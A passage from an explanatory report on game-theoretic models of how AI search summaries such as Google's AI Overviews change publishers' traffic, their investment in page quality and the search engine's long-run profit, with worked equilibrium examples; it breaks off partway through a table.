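# AI summaries in search: game-theoretic models of the search engine's long-run profit and of publishers' content quality

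## How search engines and publishers earn money, and what AI summaries change

A search engine collects web pages, ranks them and answers each query with a list of links. Since 2024, Google has placed AI summaries above many of these lists. A language model writes each summary from pages Google has found. When the summary answers a reader's question, the reader doesn't need to open a page, and the page's publisher loses a visit. Many publishers depend on these visits for income. Researchers in economics and computer science have begun to study the consequences with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Much of this work concerns the search engine's own profit, which summaries might raise at first but reduce once publishers respond.

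### The exchange of content for traffic

Google charges readers nothing for a search. Advertisers bid for places on the results page for particular words, "running shoes" for instance, and typically pay when somebody clicks on the ad. Income is then the number of paid clicks times the average price of a click. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, took both figures from the quarterly filing of Alphabet, Google's parent company: in the third quarter of 2026 paid clicks rose 8% on the year before, and the price of a click rose 4%. Together that makes growth of about 12%, which matches the rise in revenue from "Google Search and other" in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That revenue came to $63.35 billion, half of everything Alphabet took in. (The count of clicks is a little wider than search, since it includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and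 the Google Play store.)

Readers come to a search engine for the organic results, the unpaid links to pages that other people wrote, rather than for the ads. Somebody who looks up the symptoms of a cold may not click on an ad, but the habit of using Google brings the same person back to search for a flight or a mortgage, queries that advertisers pay for. The engine therefore depends on pages it did not write and mostly does not pay for.

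Publishers, in this report, are anyone who puts content on the web, from a national newspaper to a hobbyist. Many sell display advertising, the banners and boxes around an article, and earn more when more people open the page. Others sell subscriptions, and some of their future subscribers first find them through a search engine. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), analysed data from a group of news and press publishers and found that Google Search and Google's article feed, Discover, supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources together (consultation text of the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026). Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite industry estimates that 70 to 80% of visits to Wikipedia begin with an organic result.

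Publishers let Google's crawler, the program that copies pages for the search index, read their sites, and Google sends them readers in return. Usually no money changes hands and nobody negotiates a price. Google has more bargaining power because it has about 90% of the world search market, and the CMA concluded that publishers have no realistic option but to allow the crawler. A newspaper that blocked it would lose its largest outside source of readers, while Google would lose one site among a great many. In June 2026, the final decision on the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) raised the possibility of further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers".

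### What an AI summary is, and how widely Google shows it

Google's AI summaries are called AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how Google makes them. Google's systems first estimate whether a generated answer would add something to the ordinary results for a query, and whether its quality can be predicted with enough confidence. If so, the ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things, supply material, and a version of the company's Gemini model writes an answer from it. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches relevant documents and the model writes from them instead of relying on what it learned in training. The answer includes links to sources, so a reader can in principle trace each claim to a page.

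The AI summary appears above all the organic results. Google's ads may appear above, beside or below the summary, and Google has also begun to put ads inside it. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that the summaries cite. When a reader doesn't visit the cited pages, many publishers directly lose ad revenue, while the search engine still shows the reader its ads.

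Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025. *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, by Google's own count, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 and AI Mode, a separate conversational form of search, had more than 1 billion. Google's chief executive gave the same round numbers a month earlier in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). Google has not disclosed how far the two audiences overlap. By July, it had joined the two products into a single search experience, making the distinction between them less clear.

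The best evidence on how often summaries appear comes from outside Google. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries on Google from a US location in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, and summaries were noticeably less common for political topics. Trending queries lean towards the day's news, so the overall share may be quite different for ordinary searches. The gap between questions and other queries is more useful, since it indicates that publishers whose pages answer questions are the most likely to be affected.

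Nearly 30% of the websites that the summaries cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, so a summary is not just a digest of the list below it. A publisher can contribute to the answer without appearing on that page, and a publisher that ranks high may not contribute at all.

### Four links from the summary to the engine's revenue

In *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI summaries are profitable for the search engine in the long run. Much of what follows builds on their model of publishers competing for one query. The concern behind their question depends on a chain of four causal links, each of which could be strong, weak or absent.

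Publishers hold that fewer readers open a page when an AI summary has already answered their question. Google holds that summaries make searching easier, so people search more, and that the links inside the summary also bring visits. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) spoke of "billions of clicks" a week to websites through AI features. In economic terms, the summary is a substitute for the page in the publishers' account and a complement to it in Google's. Both effects can occur at once, so publishers care about the net change in visits. For English Wikipedia, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate a net loss of about 5% of search traffic.

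Publishers who expect fewer visits spend less on their pages. Suppose a recipe site earns two cents a visit and could spend $300 on testing a dish again. If the better recipe would attract 20,000 extra visits, it would bring in $400, so the testing is worth doing. If an AI summary keeps 40% of those readers from visiting, the 12,000 remaining extra visits would bring in only $240, and the owner leaves the recipe as it is. The decision depends on the extra visits that better work would earn, not on total visits. A site could lose half its readers and still have good reason to test its recipes if the remaining readers were more likely to choose the best page. The effect also varies by publisher. Wikipedia carries no advertising and its editors are volunteers, so they lose no income when visits fall.

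When publishers put less work into their pages, both the pages in the search results and the summaries a model writes from them get worse. The first effect is almost true by definition, but the second depends on how the model uses its sources. Xu and colleagues split AI summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them, largely regardless of how credible the source was. A good page therefore does not guarantee a faithful summary. But even a faithful summary of poor pages would be poor, and it could not include the results of a test that nobody has carried out.

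Worse answers make readers leave a search engine or search less often, so the engine has fewer ads to sell. Wu and colleagues' model assumes that revenue is proportional to the benefit users get from the page. This is plausible over a long enough period, but an engine with nine-tenths of the market may be able to let quality decline for some time before readers switch, if they notice at all.

Summaries also have an immediate benefit that counters the chain, because readers like quick answers and come back for more. This gain begins at launch, while the loss has to pass through all four links. The links after the first take time, since newsrooms do not dismiss reporters immediately after a bad month. Strong revenue now, such as the 12% growth in Alphabet's search business, is therefore to be expected whether or not a loss lies ahead. The long-run result depends on whether the eventual loss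 is larger than the initial gain, which cannot be determined from the directions of the effects alone.

### The older dispute over news aggregators

Publishers made a similar complaint in the 2000s and 2010s about news aggregators, sites such as Google News that gather headlines and short extracts from many newspapers. *Media, Aggregators, and the Link Economy*, a 2013 paper by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, Zsolt Katona and William Rand, gave an early formal model of the dispute, in which websites choose how much to invest in content and whether to link to one another. An aggregator makes good articles easier to find, which can bring the sites more readers overall, but it also keeps some of the revenue they would otherwise have earned. Which effect is larger depends on the circumstances. Later evidence mostly favoured the aggregators. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that traffic to other publishers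 fell when Google News dropped Associated Press articles, and that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain. They are wary of applying this result to AI summaries, with good reason, because a complete answer removes the motive to click that a headline gives the reader. In terms of the 2013 model, the intermediary now keeps a larger share of the revenue, and it is unclear whether the number of new readers has also grown.

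### Games, equilibria and the two time scales

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A strategy is a player's plan of action. The payoff is what the player gets, usually money earned minus money spent.

Two bakeries on the same street will serve as an example. Every morning each baker decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to bake fresh bread, at a cost of $30, or to reheat yesterday's for nothing. Each customer brings in $1. A baker who reheats sells to 30 people in any case. A baker who bakes sells to 70 if the rival reheats, and to 50 if both bake. After the cost of baking, the payoffs are these:

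| | The other baker bakes | The other baker reheats |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from baking | $20 | $40 |
| Payoff from reheating | $30 | $30 |

Baking earns more than reheating only if the other baker reheats. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium on this street, the first baker always bakes and the second always reheats, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each baker bakes with probability one half each morning. Baking then earns $20 or $40 with equal probability, or $30 on average, the same as reheating, so neither baker has a reason to change. A strategy that chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Randomizing is useful in practice because if a baker always baked on Mondays, the rival would learn to reheat on Mondays.

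Suppose the city moves a bus stop and the number of customers falls by a tenth in every case. In the short run, each baker still bakes on half of the mornings, and the street serves 81 customers on an average day instead of 90. But baking now earns less on average than reheating. It earns $33 against a rival who reheats and $15 against one who bakes, while reheating earns $27 either way. In the new long-run equilibrium, each baker bakes on only a third of the mornings. The share of days without fresh bread rises from one in four to four in nine, more passers-by walk on, and the street serves 74 customers on an average day. The bakers' response causes nearly half of the total loss of customers.

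The result depends on which equilibrium the street was in. If one baker had always baked while the other always reheated, losing a tenth of the customers would have changed neither baker's choice. A change would have required a loss of more than a quarter. Anyone modelling publishers therefore has to establish which equilibria exist before predicting how a fall in traffic will affect their work. The long run in such a model is the state in which every player has finished adjusting, and the model doesn't specify whether publishers need six months or ten years to reach it.

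## Setting up the game between publishers and a search engine

Wu and colleagues model a single search query. A fixed number of publishers, n, each have one page that answers the query and decide how much effort to put into that page. The search engine ranks the pages, readers click on some of them, and each click earns the page's publisher money. The engine earns more when readers get more out of the results page. An AI summary changes which results readers look at, and so changes the return on a publisher's effort.

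### What publishers choose

Effort is a number x between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that a reader who examines a page's entry in the results finds it attractive enough to click. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), a model of competition between creators on online platforms, uses the same scale and interpretation for quality.

A search engine can estimate this probability from clicks, but it can't observe how many hours somebody spent on an article. The drawback is that a page counts as serving readers if it attracts them, even with a misleading headline. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) describes a model by Immorlica and colleagues in which creators can invest in clickbait as well as in quality. In that model, the two tend to rise together, and a platform that optimizes for engagement can leave its users worse off. In Wu and colleagues' model,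 more clicks at a given rank always mean a better page.

A model in which publishers choose only their level of effort suits the question of whether they will invest less, but it can't represent a publisher who rewrites good pages to suit a language model or withholds them from it. Two papers allow for these choices. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) treats each page as a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. Publishers decide where to place their pages and compete for citations in an AI-written answer, but they lose some payoff for moving away from what they originally wanted to write. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), creators choose both the quality of their content and whether to share it with the platform's AI.

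In the main version of the model, all publishers have the same costs. An extension divides them into experts, who can write a good page at low cost, and non-experts, who can't. Wu and colleagues give the example of advanced mathematics queries, where Wikipedia and Math Stack Exchange dominate.

### How readers click

The game uses the position-based click model from research on search engines, which is described in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017). In this model, a reader clicks a result if they examine it and then find it attractive. The probability of examining it depends only on its rank, and the probability of finding it attractive depends only on the page. The first probability is the position bias, which is p1 for the top result, p2 for the next and so on. A page with effort x at rank j therefore receives an average of x·pj clicks per search.

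The rest of the model uses the following invented numbers. Three publishers compete, and the AI summary, when there is one, has a position bias p0 of 0.9.

| Rank | Effort | Position bias without a summary | Position bias with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Without a summary, the top two pages together receive 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93 clicks per search. Swapping them would reduce the total to 0.87. To maximize clicks, an engine should put the most attractive pages where most readers look, which is a good reason to assume that it ranks pages by effort.

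The assumption that position bias falls with rank has empirical support, since readers usually start at the top. It also matters for publishers' incentives. Wu and colleagues consider a case with two publishers in which the lower rank gets more attention. The highest effort either publisher makes is then equal to the lowest effort either makes when the same two position biases are in the usual order. Publishers have little reason to improve a page if doing so moves it to a rank that gets less attention.

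Strict ranking gives a large reward for a small lead. With the position biases above, a page with effort 0.51 receives 0.459 clicks at rank 1, and a rival with effort 0.50 receives 0.30 at rank 2, so 2% more effort brings 53% more clicks. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* also considers rewards proportional to quality, under which a small improvement brings only a small gain. Real search engines are probably somewhere in between, because they measure quality with error and a slightly better page doesn't always win. The jump in traffic strongly affects the game's solution, in which publishers choose their effort at random.

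A more serious objection is to the assumption that whether a reader examines a result depends only on its rank. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) distinguishes this approach from models in which examination depends on the reader's earlier clicks, and from others in which it depends on the relevance of the earlier results as well. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested several explanations by changing the order of results on a major search engine. Simple position-based models did not fit the clicks well. The best explanation for the top ranks was a "cascade" model, in which readers go down the list and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile page.

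In a cascade, only three in ten readers get past a first result with effort 0.7, so the second result, with effort 0.5, receives 0.15 clicks per search instead of 0.30. A publisher's traffic then depends on the quality of the pages above it as well as their number. Wu and colleagues' choice makes the game much easier to solve, because the traffic available at each rank is fixed.

### What a publisher earns

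A publisher whose page has effort x and appears at rank j receives the payoff

x·pj − γx^β

The first term is revenue, measured in units of the income from one click, and the second is the cost of effort. Xu and colleagues describe advertising as the main source of income for digital publishers, which supports the revenue term. The term fits a newspaper that relies on subscriptions less well, since one future subscriber may be worth thousands of casual visitors.

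The payoff resembles those in contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions in which everyone spends effort, whether or not they win. In the standard contest described by Golrezaei and colleagues, a creator at rank k receives pk − x^β, where pk is the prize for that rank and x is the creator's effort. The prize depends on rank alone, which suits a platform that chooses one item to show each user and pays its creator each time. A search result earns nothing until somebody clicks on it, so Wu and colleagues multiply the prize by effort. Effort then raises a page's earnings in two ways, by improving its rank and by attracting more of the readers who examine it at that rank.

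The multiplication gives even a publisher with no hope of moving up the list a reason to do some work. With γ = 1 and β = 2, for example, the cost is x². Consider a publisher who is certain to come third and get a position bias of 0.3. In the standard contest, the publisher receives 0.3 whatever the page is like, and so does best with no effort. In Wu and colleagues' game, the payoff is 0.3x − x², which is highest at x = 0.15.

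Multiplying the prize by effort also changes how publishers respond to an AI summary. Suppose a summary lowered every position bias by the same amount, say 0.1. In the standard contest, every publisher would lose 0.1 at any level of effort, and the gaps between ranks would stay the same, so nobody would have a reason to work less. When effort multiplies the prize, each unit of effort earns less at every rank, so publishers cut back. The prediction that a general loss of traffic lowers quality therefore depends largely on this feature of the payoff. The feature is realistic for search and has precedents. Cohen, Kaplan and Sela, for example, analysed contests with effort-dependent rewards in *Optimal rewards in contests*. In their model the contest designer chooses how the reward depends on effort, while here readers' clicks determine it.

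### What effort costs

In the cost term γx^β, γ sets the general level of cost and the cost exponent β sets how quickly cost rises with effort. Wu and colleagues assume that cost is convex, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. For example, correcting the mistakes in a bad article is much easier than making a good article a little better. With β = 2 and γ = 1, raising effort from 0.2 to 0.3 costs 0.05, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.17.

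A higher β means a lower cost, because x is at most 1 and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. For example, an effort of 0.5 has a cost of 0.25 when β = 2 but only about 0.06 when β = 4. Wu and colleagues associate low values of β with specialized topics such as academic research, and high values with entertainment and everyday life.

Their description of the equilibrium needs only strictly convex costs, but their results on payments to publishers need β to be at least 2, because one step of the proof relies on it. Such results can depend heavily on the shape of the cost curve. Golrezaei and colleagues show that in the standard contest, a designer who wants the highest average quality should give the whole prize to the winner if β is below 1, and divide it equally among everyone except the last if β is above 1.

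Convex costs also leave out fixed costs. A reporter may have to spend three weeks on an investigation before there is anything to publish, and a publisher who can no longer afford this may drop the investigation instead of doing it a little less well. Wu and colleagues also have no data on real publishers' costs. They point out that a search engine could infer β and γ from how attractive pages are across many similar queries, but they lack that data too and try values of β from 2 to 8.

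### The search engine's profit

The engine's expected profit is

α × (Σ E[x(i)]·pi + h(μ)·p0) − payments to publishers

x(i) is the i-th highest effort, and E is its average value, which the formula needs because publishers choose effort at random. The sum runs over all the organic results. Each term is the number of clicks on one result, which Wu and colleagues treat as the benefit users get from it. The next term, h(μ)·p0, is the benefit of the AI summary. It multiplies the summary's quality, h(μ), which depends on the publishers' average effort, μ, by the probability that a reader examines the summary, p0. The sum and this term add up to user welfare, which profitability, α, converts into revenue. Since a click on a publisher's page is worth 1, α = 3 means that a unit of welfare earns the engine three times as much as a click earns a publisher. Without payments, α does not affect whether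 a summary raises or lowers profit, because it multiplies welfare both with and without the summary.

The search engine can pay publishers, but by default it pays nothing. A payment rate ci raises the revenue of the publisher at rank i from x·pi to x·(pi + ci), so a better page earns a larger payment.

In the model, an AI summary only replaces the old position biases with new ones and adds h(μ)·p0 to welfare. The publishers' payoff keeps the same form, so the same method solves the game with and without a summary. In a click experiment that Wu and colleagues ran with 50 participants, a summary without citations lowered the position bias of the top result from 0.99 to 0.76. The position biases can also account for citations, since a link inside the summary raises the probability that a reader examines the cited page.

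In the three-publisher example, user welfare without a summary is 0.63 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 1.02. With a summary and unchanged effort, the links contribute 0.53. Average effort μ is 0.5. If the summary is as good as the average page, so that h(μ) = μ, it contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and total welfare falls to 0.98. If h(μ) = √μ, the summary's quality is 0.71, it contributes 0.64, and total welfare rises to 1.17. The engine loses 4% with the linear h and gains 14% with the square root, while publishers lose 48% of their revenue in both cases. All the publishers would lose money at these effort levels, which is why the long-run result can differ so much.

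The formula does not count time saved as a benefit to readers. It assigns four units of benefit to someone who clicks on four pages before finding an answer, but only one to someone who reads a perfect summary and leaves. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* warns that users' satisfaction may not increase with the number of clicks. Wu and colleagues explain the lower position biases as a loss to readers who don't get what they need from the summary and have less time left for other pages. But the formula subtracts lost clicks for all readers, including those who no longer needed to click. This makes a summary look worse than it is, particularly for a simple factual question.

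The summary-quality function h is increasing and concave, so better pages make a better summary, but with diminishing returns. A language model can often write a decent answer from mediocre pages, and improving pages that are already good changes the answer little. Wu and colleagues try h(μ) = μ, where μ is average effort, and the square through fifth roots of μ. At an average effort of 0.5, the fifth root gives a summary quality of 0.87, so it represents a very capable model. Concavity is harder to defend when the answer depends on a single discovery that no publisher has made yet.

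Averaging the publishers' effort is also questionable. If one page has effort 0.9 and nine have 0.1, the average is 0.18, but a system that picks its sources well could write the summary from the one good page. Dekel and colleagues represent the answer as a mixture of the k pages closest to the question and a second component, which can stand for what the language model already knows. This is closer to how retrieval-augmented generation works, and it allows a useful answer even when the pages are poor. In Wu and colleagues' model, whichever root is used, the summary is worthless if publishers make no effort, so the engine depends completely on its current publishers.

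The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the quality of the summary does not affect the position biases, so a useless summary draws as many readers away from the links as an excellent one. In reality, people are more likely to scroll down after a bad answer. This matters in the long run because if publishers cut their effort and summaries got worse, some readers would return to the links, which would restore part of the publishers' incentive to put in effort. Wu and colleagues call for research on how the capability of summaries affects position biases.

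### What the model leaves out

Advertisements enter the model only through α. Wu and colleagues also removed them from the test pages in their experiment, so their position biases do not reflect competition from ads for attention. The assumption that revenue is proportional to welfare excludes the possibility that a reader who finds neither the summary nor the links helpful clicks on an ad instead, so that the engine earns more from a worse page. The profit function also omits the cost of generating summaries, which makes them look more profitable. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), which compares advertising with subscriptions as ways to pay for AI answers, notes that these answers need expensive computation, whereas traditional search is comparatively cheap to run. An engine that charged for its answers would not fit the formula easily either, since its income would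 depend on how many people subscribe.

The number of publishers is fixed, and none of them ever wants to leave, because without fixed costs a page can always make a small profit at some low level of effort, however little traffic remains. In the example, a publisher certain of last place can still earn 0.0225 by choosing an effort of 0.15. Real publishers have rent and salaries to pay and can close, and new ones can start up when a topic becomes profitable. Publishers can also block crawlers, and *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) includes such refusals in a model of the web as a shared resource, which publishers have to renew as old content goes out of date.

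Peyronnet's model also follows changes over time, while Wu and colleagues only compare two equilibria. Their comparison can't show, for instance, that an archive of good articles might keep summaries useful long after publishers cut back. The engine in their model also can't be short-sighted, a problem that Chan (2026) examines in *AI and the Collapse of the www*. Chan's AI platform gives too little weight to the production of future content and so sends publishers too few visits. Fewer visits also leave less evidence about which sources are good, which weakens conventional search. This effect is absent from Wu and colleagues' model because their engine always ranks pages by their true effort, however few people click on them.

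The game has only one search engine. Dissatisfied readers produce less revenue, and α is the same whether or not they have a good alternative. If a rival used the same publishers' pages, an engine that paid for better content would share the benefit with that rival. Peyronnet considers several engines, and later sections cover this case and the other omissions.

Finally, AI can also write web pages. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models competition between AI-generated content and human creators, where the AI's capability depends on human work that loses value as it ages. In Wu and colleagues' model, AI writes only the summary. Publishers who write with AI tools would have a lower γ, which could offset some of the lost incentive. But an easily produced page that only repeats what other pages contain may attract clicks without adding anything a summary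 could use, and the model would still count it towards the average effort on which the summary's quality depends.

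## Working out how much quality publishers supply

The effect of an AI summary on the quality of web pages depends on how publishers respond when position biases change, so the first step is to find how much effort they make at given position biases. An example with two publishers competing for one query shows the method. The position biases are p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.4, and effort x costs each publisher x² (γ = 1 and β = 2).

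### Why equal publishers do not settle on fixed efforts

Suppose both publishers choose an effort of 0.3. The engine breaks the tie at random, so each gets an average position bias of 0.6 and a payoff of 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.09. A publisher who makes slightly more effort is certain to take first place, which raises its payoff to almost 0.15. Publishers have the same incentive at any shared effort where first place is worth having. At higher efforts, even first place loses money, so both publishers would rather cut back.

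Unequal fixed efforts don't last either. The publisher in second place receives 0.4x − x², which is highest at x = 0.2, with a payoff of 0.04. The leader receives 0.8x − x², so against a rival at 0.2 it does best at 0.4. But the publisher in second place can then choose 0.41, take first place and earn almost 0.16. The former leader responds with 0.42, and the two keep overtaking each other until effort reaches about 0.746. At that point first place yields only 0.04, the same as second place at 0.2. One publisher drops back to 0.2, the other lowers its effort to 0.4, and the cycle repeats.

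Golrezaei and colleagues prove a similar result for contests with a fixed prize for each rank. There is no equilibrium in fixed efforts if any two ranks have different prizes, and nobody makes any effort if all the prizes are equal. In both models, fixed efforts are unstable because a player's reward jumps when they overtake another player. If a search engine measured quality with enough error, a tiny lead in quality would no longer guarantee first place, and fixed efforts could be stable.

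With exact ranking, every equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Wu and colleagues prove that any number of equal publishers have exactly one equilibrium, in which they all draw their effort from the same probability distribution. They first show that all the publishers earn the same payoff, because a publisher who earned less than a rival could choose an effort just above the rival's highest and do at least as well. Next, they show that no publisher chooses any single effort with positive probability, because the others would gain by choosing slightly more. Finally, they show that all the publishers use the same distribution, because otherwise one publisher would face weaker competition than another at some effort and earn more from an equally good page.

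The two bakeries described earlier had three equilibria, and the effect of losing customers depended on which one they were in. Equal publishers have only one equilibrium, so the prediction is more definite, but this result requires each rank to get strictly more attention than the next. Wu and colleagues point out that in contests where several of the lowest ranks earn the same reward, some players may make minimal effort while others compete. The lower part of a results page is close to this case. In their click experiment, when the summary cited no sources, the position biases of ranks six to nine were all between 0.139 and 0.157.

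### The indifference condition

A publisher is willing to choose at random only among efforts that pay equally well. This requirement, called the indifference condition, determines the equilibrium. Let F(x) be the probability that a publisher's effort is at most x. With n equal publishers, every effort x that they might choose has to satisfy

x · Σ C(n−1, i−1) · F(x)^(n−i) · (1 − F(x))^(i−1) · pi − γx^β = u

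The sum runs over ranks i = 1 to n. A page appears at rank i when exactly i − 1 of its n − 1 rivals have higher effort, and C(n−1, i−1) is the number of ways to pick those rivals. The sum is therefore the average position bias of a page with effort x. The payoff u is the same for every x in the range.

The lowest effort in the range is the easiest to find. A publisher who chooses it is certain to come last, because ties have zero probability, and so it must be the best effort for somebody in last place. The payoff there, x·pn − γx^β, is highest when

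x = (pn / (γβ))^(1/(β−1))

Substituting this effort into the payoff gives u = (1 − 1/β) · pn · x. A publisher who chooses the highest effort is certain to come first, so the highest effort is the largest x that solves x·p1 − γx^β = u. At that effort, coming first gives the same payoff as coming last.

In the two-publisher example the lowest effort is 0.4/2 = 0.2, and u is 0.04. The highest effort solves 0.8x − x² = 0.04, which gives 0.746. Between these limits a publisher with effort x ranks first with probability F(x), so the condition becomes

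x · (0.8F(x) + 0.4(1 − F(x))) − x² = 0.04

and therefore

F(x) = (0.04 + x²) / (0.4x) − 1

The table below checks the solution at several effort levels, assuming the rival follows the equilibrium strategy. The effort levels in the first and last rows are outside the range.

| Effort | Chance of ranking first | Average position bias | Revenue | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
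| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.746 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.597 | 0.557 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

Few pages have an effort near 0.2 and higher efforts are more common, so half of all pages have an effort above 0.524. The mean is 0.515. The better of the two pages has an average effort of 0.597, and the worse one has an average of 0.433. The search engine's revenue depends on both of these averages because they determine what readers find at each rank.

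Publishers spend most of their revenue competing for first place. Average revenue is 0.325 and average cost is 0.285, which leaves a profit of 0.04, the same as a publisher could make by always coming second. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), a model of content producers on recommendation platforms, competition removes all profit if producers make the same kind of content, but they can profit if they specialize. Publishers in Wu and colleagues' model can't specialize within a single query, but they keep a small profit because even the last result gets some clicks.

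### How effort responds to a loss of attention

Suppose an AI summary multiplies every position bias by the same number s. For example, s is 0.75 if the summary takes away a quarter of readers' attention at every rank.

The new equilibrium is the old one with every publisher's effort multiplied by s^(1/(β−1)). Multiplying all efforts by a number k leaves the ranking unchanged, multiplies revenue at each rank by ks, and multiplies cost by k^β. These two factors are equal when k = s^(1/(β−1)). All payoffs, including those from efforts nobody chooses, are then the old ones multiplied by the same constant, so nobody has a new reason to deviate. This rule also follows from two intermediate results that Wu and colleagues use in their analysis of payments.

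With β = 2 and s = 0.75, mean effort in the example falls by a quarter, from 0.515 to 0.386. The range of effort shifts down to 0.15 to 0.560, and the payoff falls from 0.04 to 0.0225. With β = 4, mean effort falls by only about 9%, from 0.728 to 0.662. The percentages in the next table hold for any number of equal publishers.

| Cost exponent β | Fall in effort when s = 0.75 | Fall in clicks when s = 0.75 |
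|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 13% | 35% |
| 4 | 9% | 32% |
| 8 | 4% | 28% |

Clicks fall by more than a quarter because fewer readers examine each page and those who do find it less attractive. With β = 2, visits fall by 44% in the long run. The summary directly removes only 25% of visits, and the rest of the fall comes from lower page quality.

The cost exponent β determines how much publishers reduce their effort when a summary cuts their revenue. Publishers increase effort until the cost of a little more equals the revenue it brings, so if a summary cuts that revenue by a quarter, this marginal cost must also fall by a quarter. With β = 2, marginal cost is proportional to effort x, so effort falls by a quarter. With β = 4, it is proportional to x³, so effort falls by only 9%. If specialist topics have lower exponents than everyday ones, as Wu and colleagues assume, the same loss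 of attention will damage an explanation of a rare disease much more than a list of birthday presents.

In this model, the shape of its cost curve, not its expense, makes specialist content vulnerable. Doubling γ would halve the effort of publishers with β = 2, but a summary would still reduce that effort by the same percentage. A specialist page with a high γ and a high β would be expensive to write, yet a summary would hardly change its quality.

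How much publishers respond also depends on how they earn their reward. In the fixed-prize contest of Golrezaei and colleagues, multiplying every prize by s multiplies effort by s^(1/β). With β = 2, cutting every prize by a quarter reduces effort by 13%. This is about half the reduction in Wu and colleagues' game, where effort also brings more clicks at the same rank.

Real summaries reduce attention by different proportions at different ranks. In the click experiment, a summary without citations lowered the position bias of the fourth result by 46% and that of the ninth by only 6%. Publishers' effort depends on how these losses are distributed across ranks as well as on their total. In the two-publisher example, suppose a summary takes 0.1 from both position biases, leaving 0.7 and 0.3. Mean effort falls to 0.443. If the summary instead takes 0.2 from the top result alone, leaving 0.6 and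 0.4, the average position bias is the same but mean effort falls to 0.393, because publishers have less to gain from first place and compete less hard for it. Their payoff depends only on the position bias of the last rank, so it stays at 0.04 even though the quality of their pages declines.

### When some publishers have lower costs

The results so far are for publishers with equal costs, such as large news organizations covering the same event. They change when experts compete with non-experts, whose costs are higher.

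Suppose the second publisher in the example, the non-expert, now has a cost parameter γ of 2, while the first, the expert, still has 1. Fixed efforts become stable, with the expert choosing 0.4 and coming first and the non-expert choosing 0.1 and coming second. If the non-expert overtook the expert, it would earn revenue of just over 0.32 at a cost of just over 0.32, which is worse than the payoff of 0.02 from staying second. The expert makes less effort than its average of 0.515 against an equal rival, even though its own costs have not changed, because a weaker competitor gives it less reason to work hard.

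Wu and colleagues show that the equilibrium is unique when two publishers have unequal costs. Its form depends on whether the non-expert would gain by matching the expert's best effort. In the example, efforts are fixed if the non-expert's cost parameter is at least about 1.87 times the expert's. If the ratio is smaller, both publishers choose their efforts at random over a common range, and each also has a positive probability of making exactly their own lowest effort.

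Fixed efforts are also possible with more publishers if all their costs differ. With a power cost function, it is enough for each publisher's cost parameter to be at least β times the next lowest one. Wu and colleagues give an example with β = 2, position biases of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and cost parameters of 1, 2 and 4, in which the efforts are 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05. Smaller differences produce complicated patterns. In another example with three publishers, they varied the middle publisher's cost between those of the other two, which were 20% apart, and found six forms of equilibrium.

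The analysis therefore focuses on two groups of publishers, experts and non-experts. Members of each group have the same costs and use the same strategy. Experts always earn more than non-experts and tend to make more effort. The equilibrium is called separated if the two groups' ranges of effort do not overlap, and hybrid if they do.

In a separated equilibrium, the experts fill the top ranks and compete with one another as if there were no non-experts. If there are five experts, the lowest effort among them is usually the best effort for rank five. The non-experts compete for the ranks below in the same way. This equilibrium holds as long as no non-expert would gain by trying hard enough to compete with the experts. Wu and colleagues calculated the following examples, all with β = 3. The position biases are the same in the first two rows and different in the third.

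| Experts and non-experts | Cost parameters | Experts' efforts | Non-experts' efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 0.374 to 0.884 | 0.141 to 0.308 |
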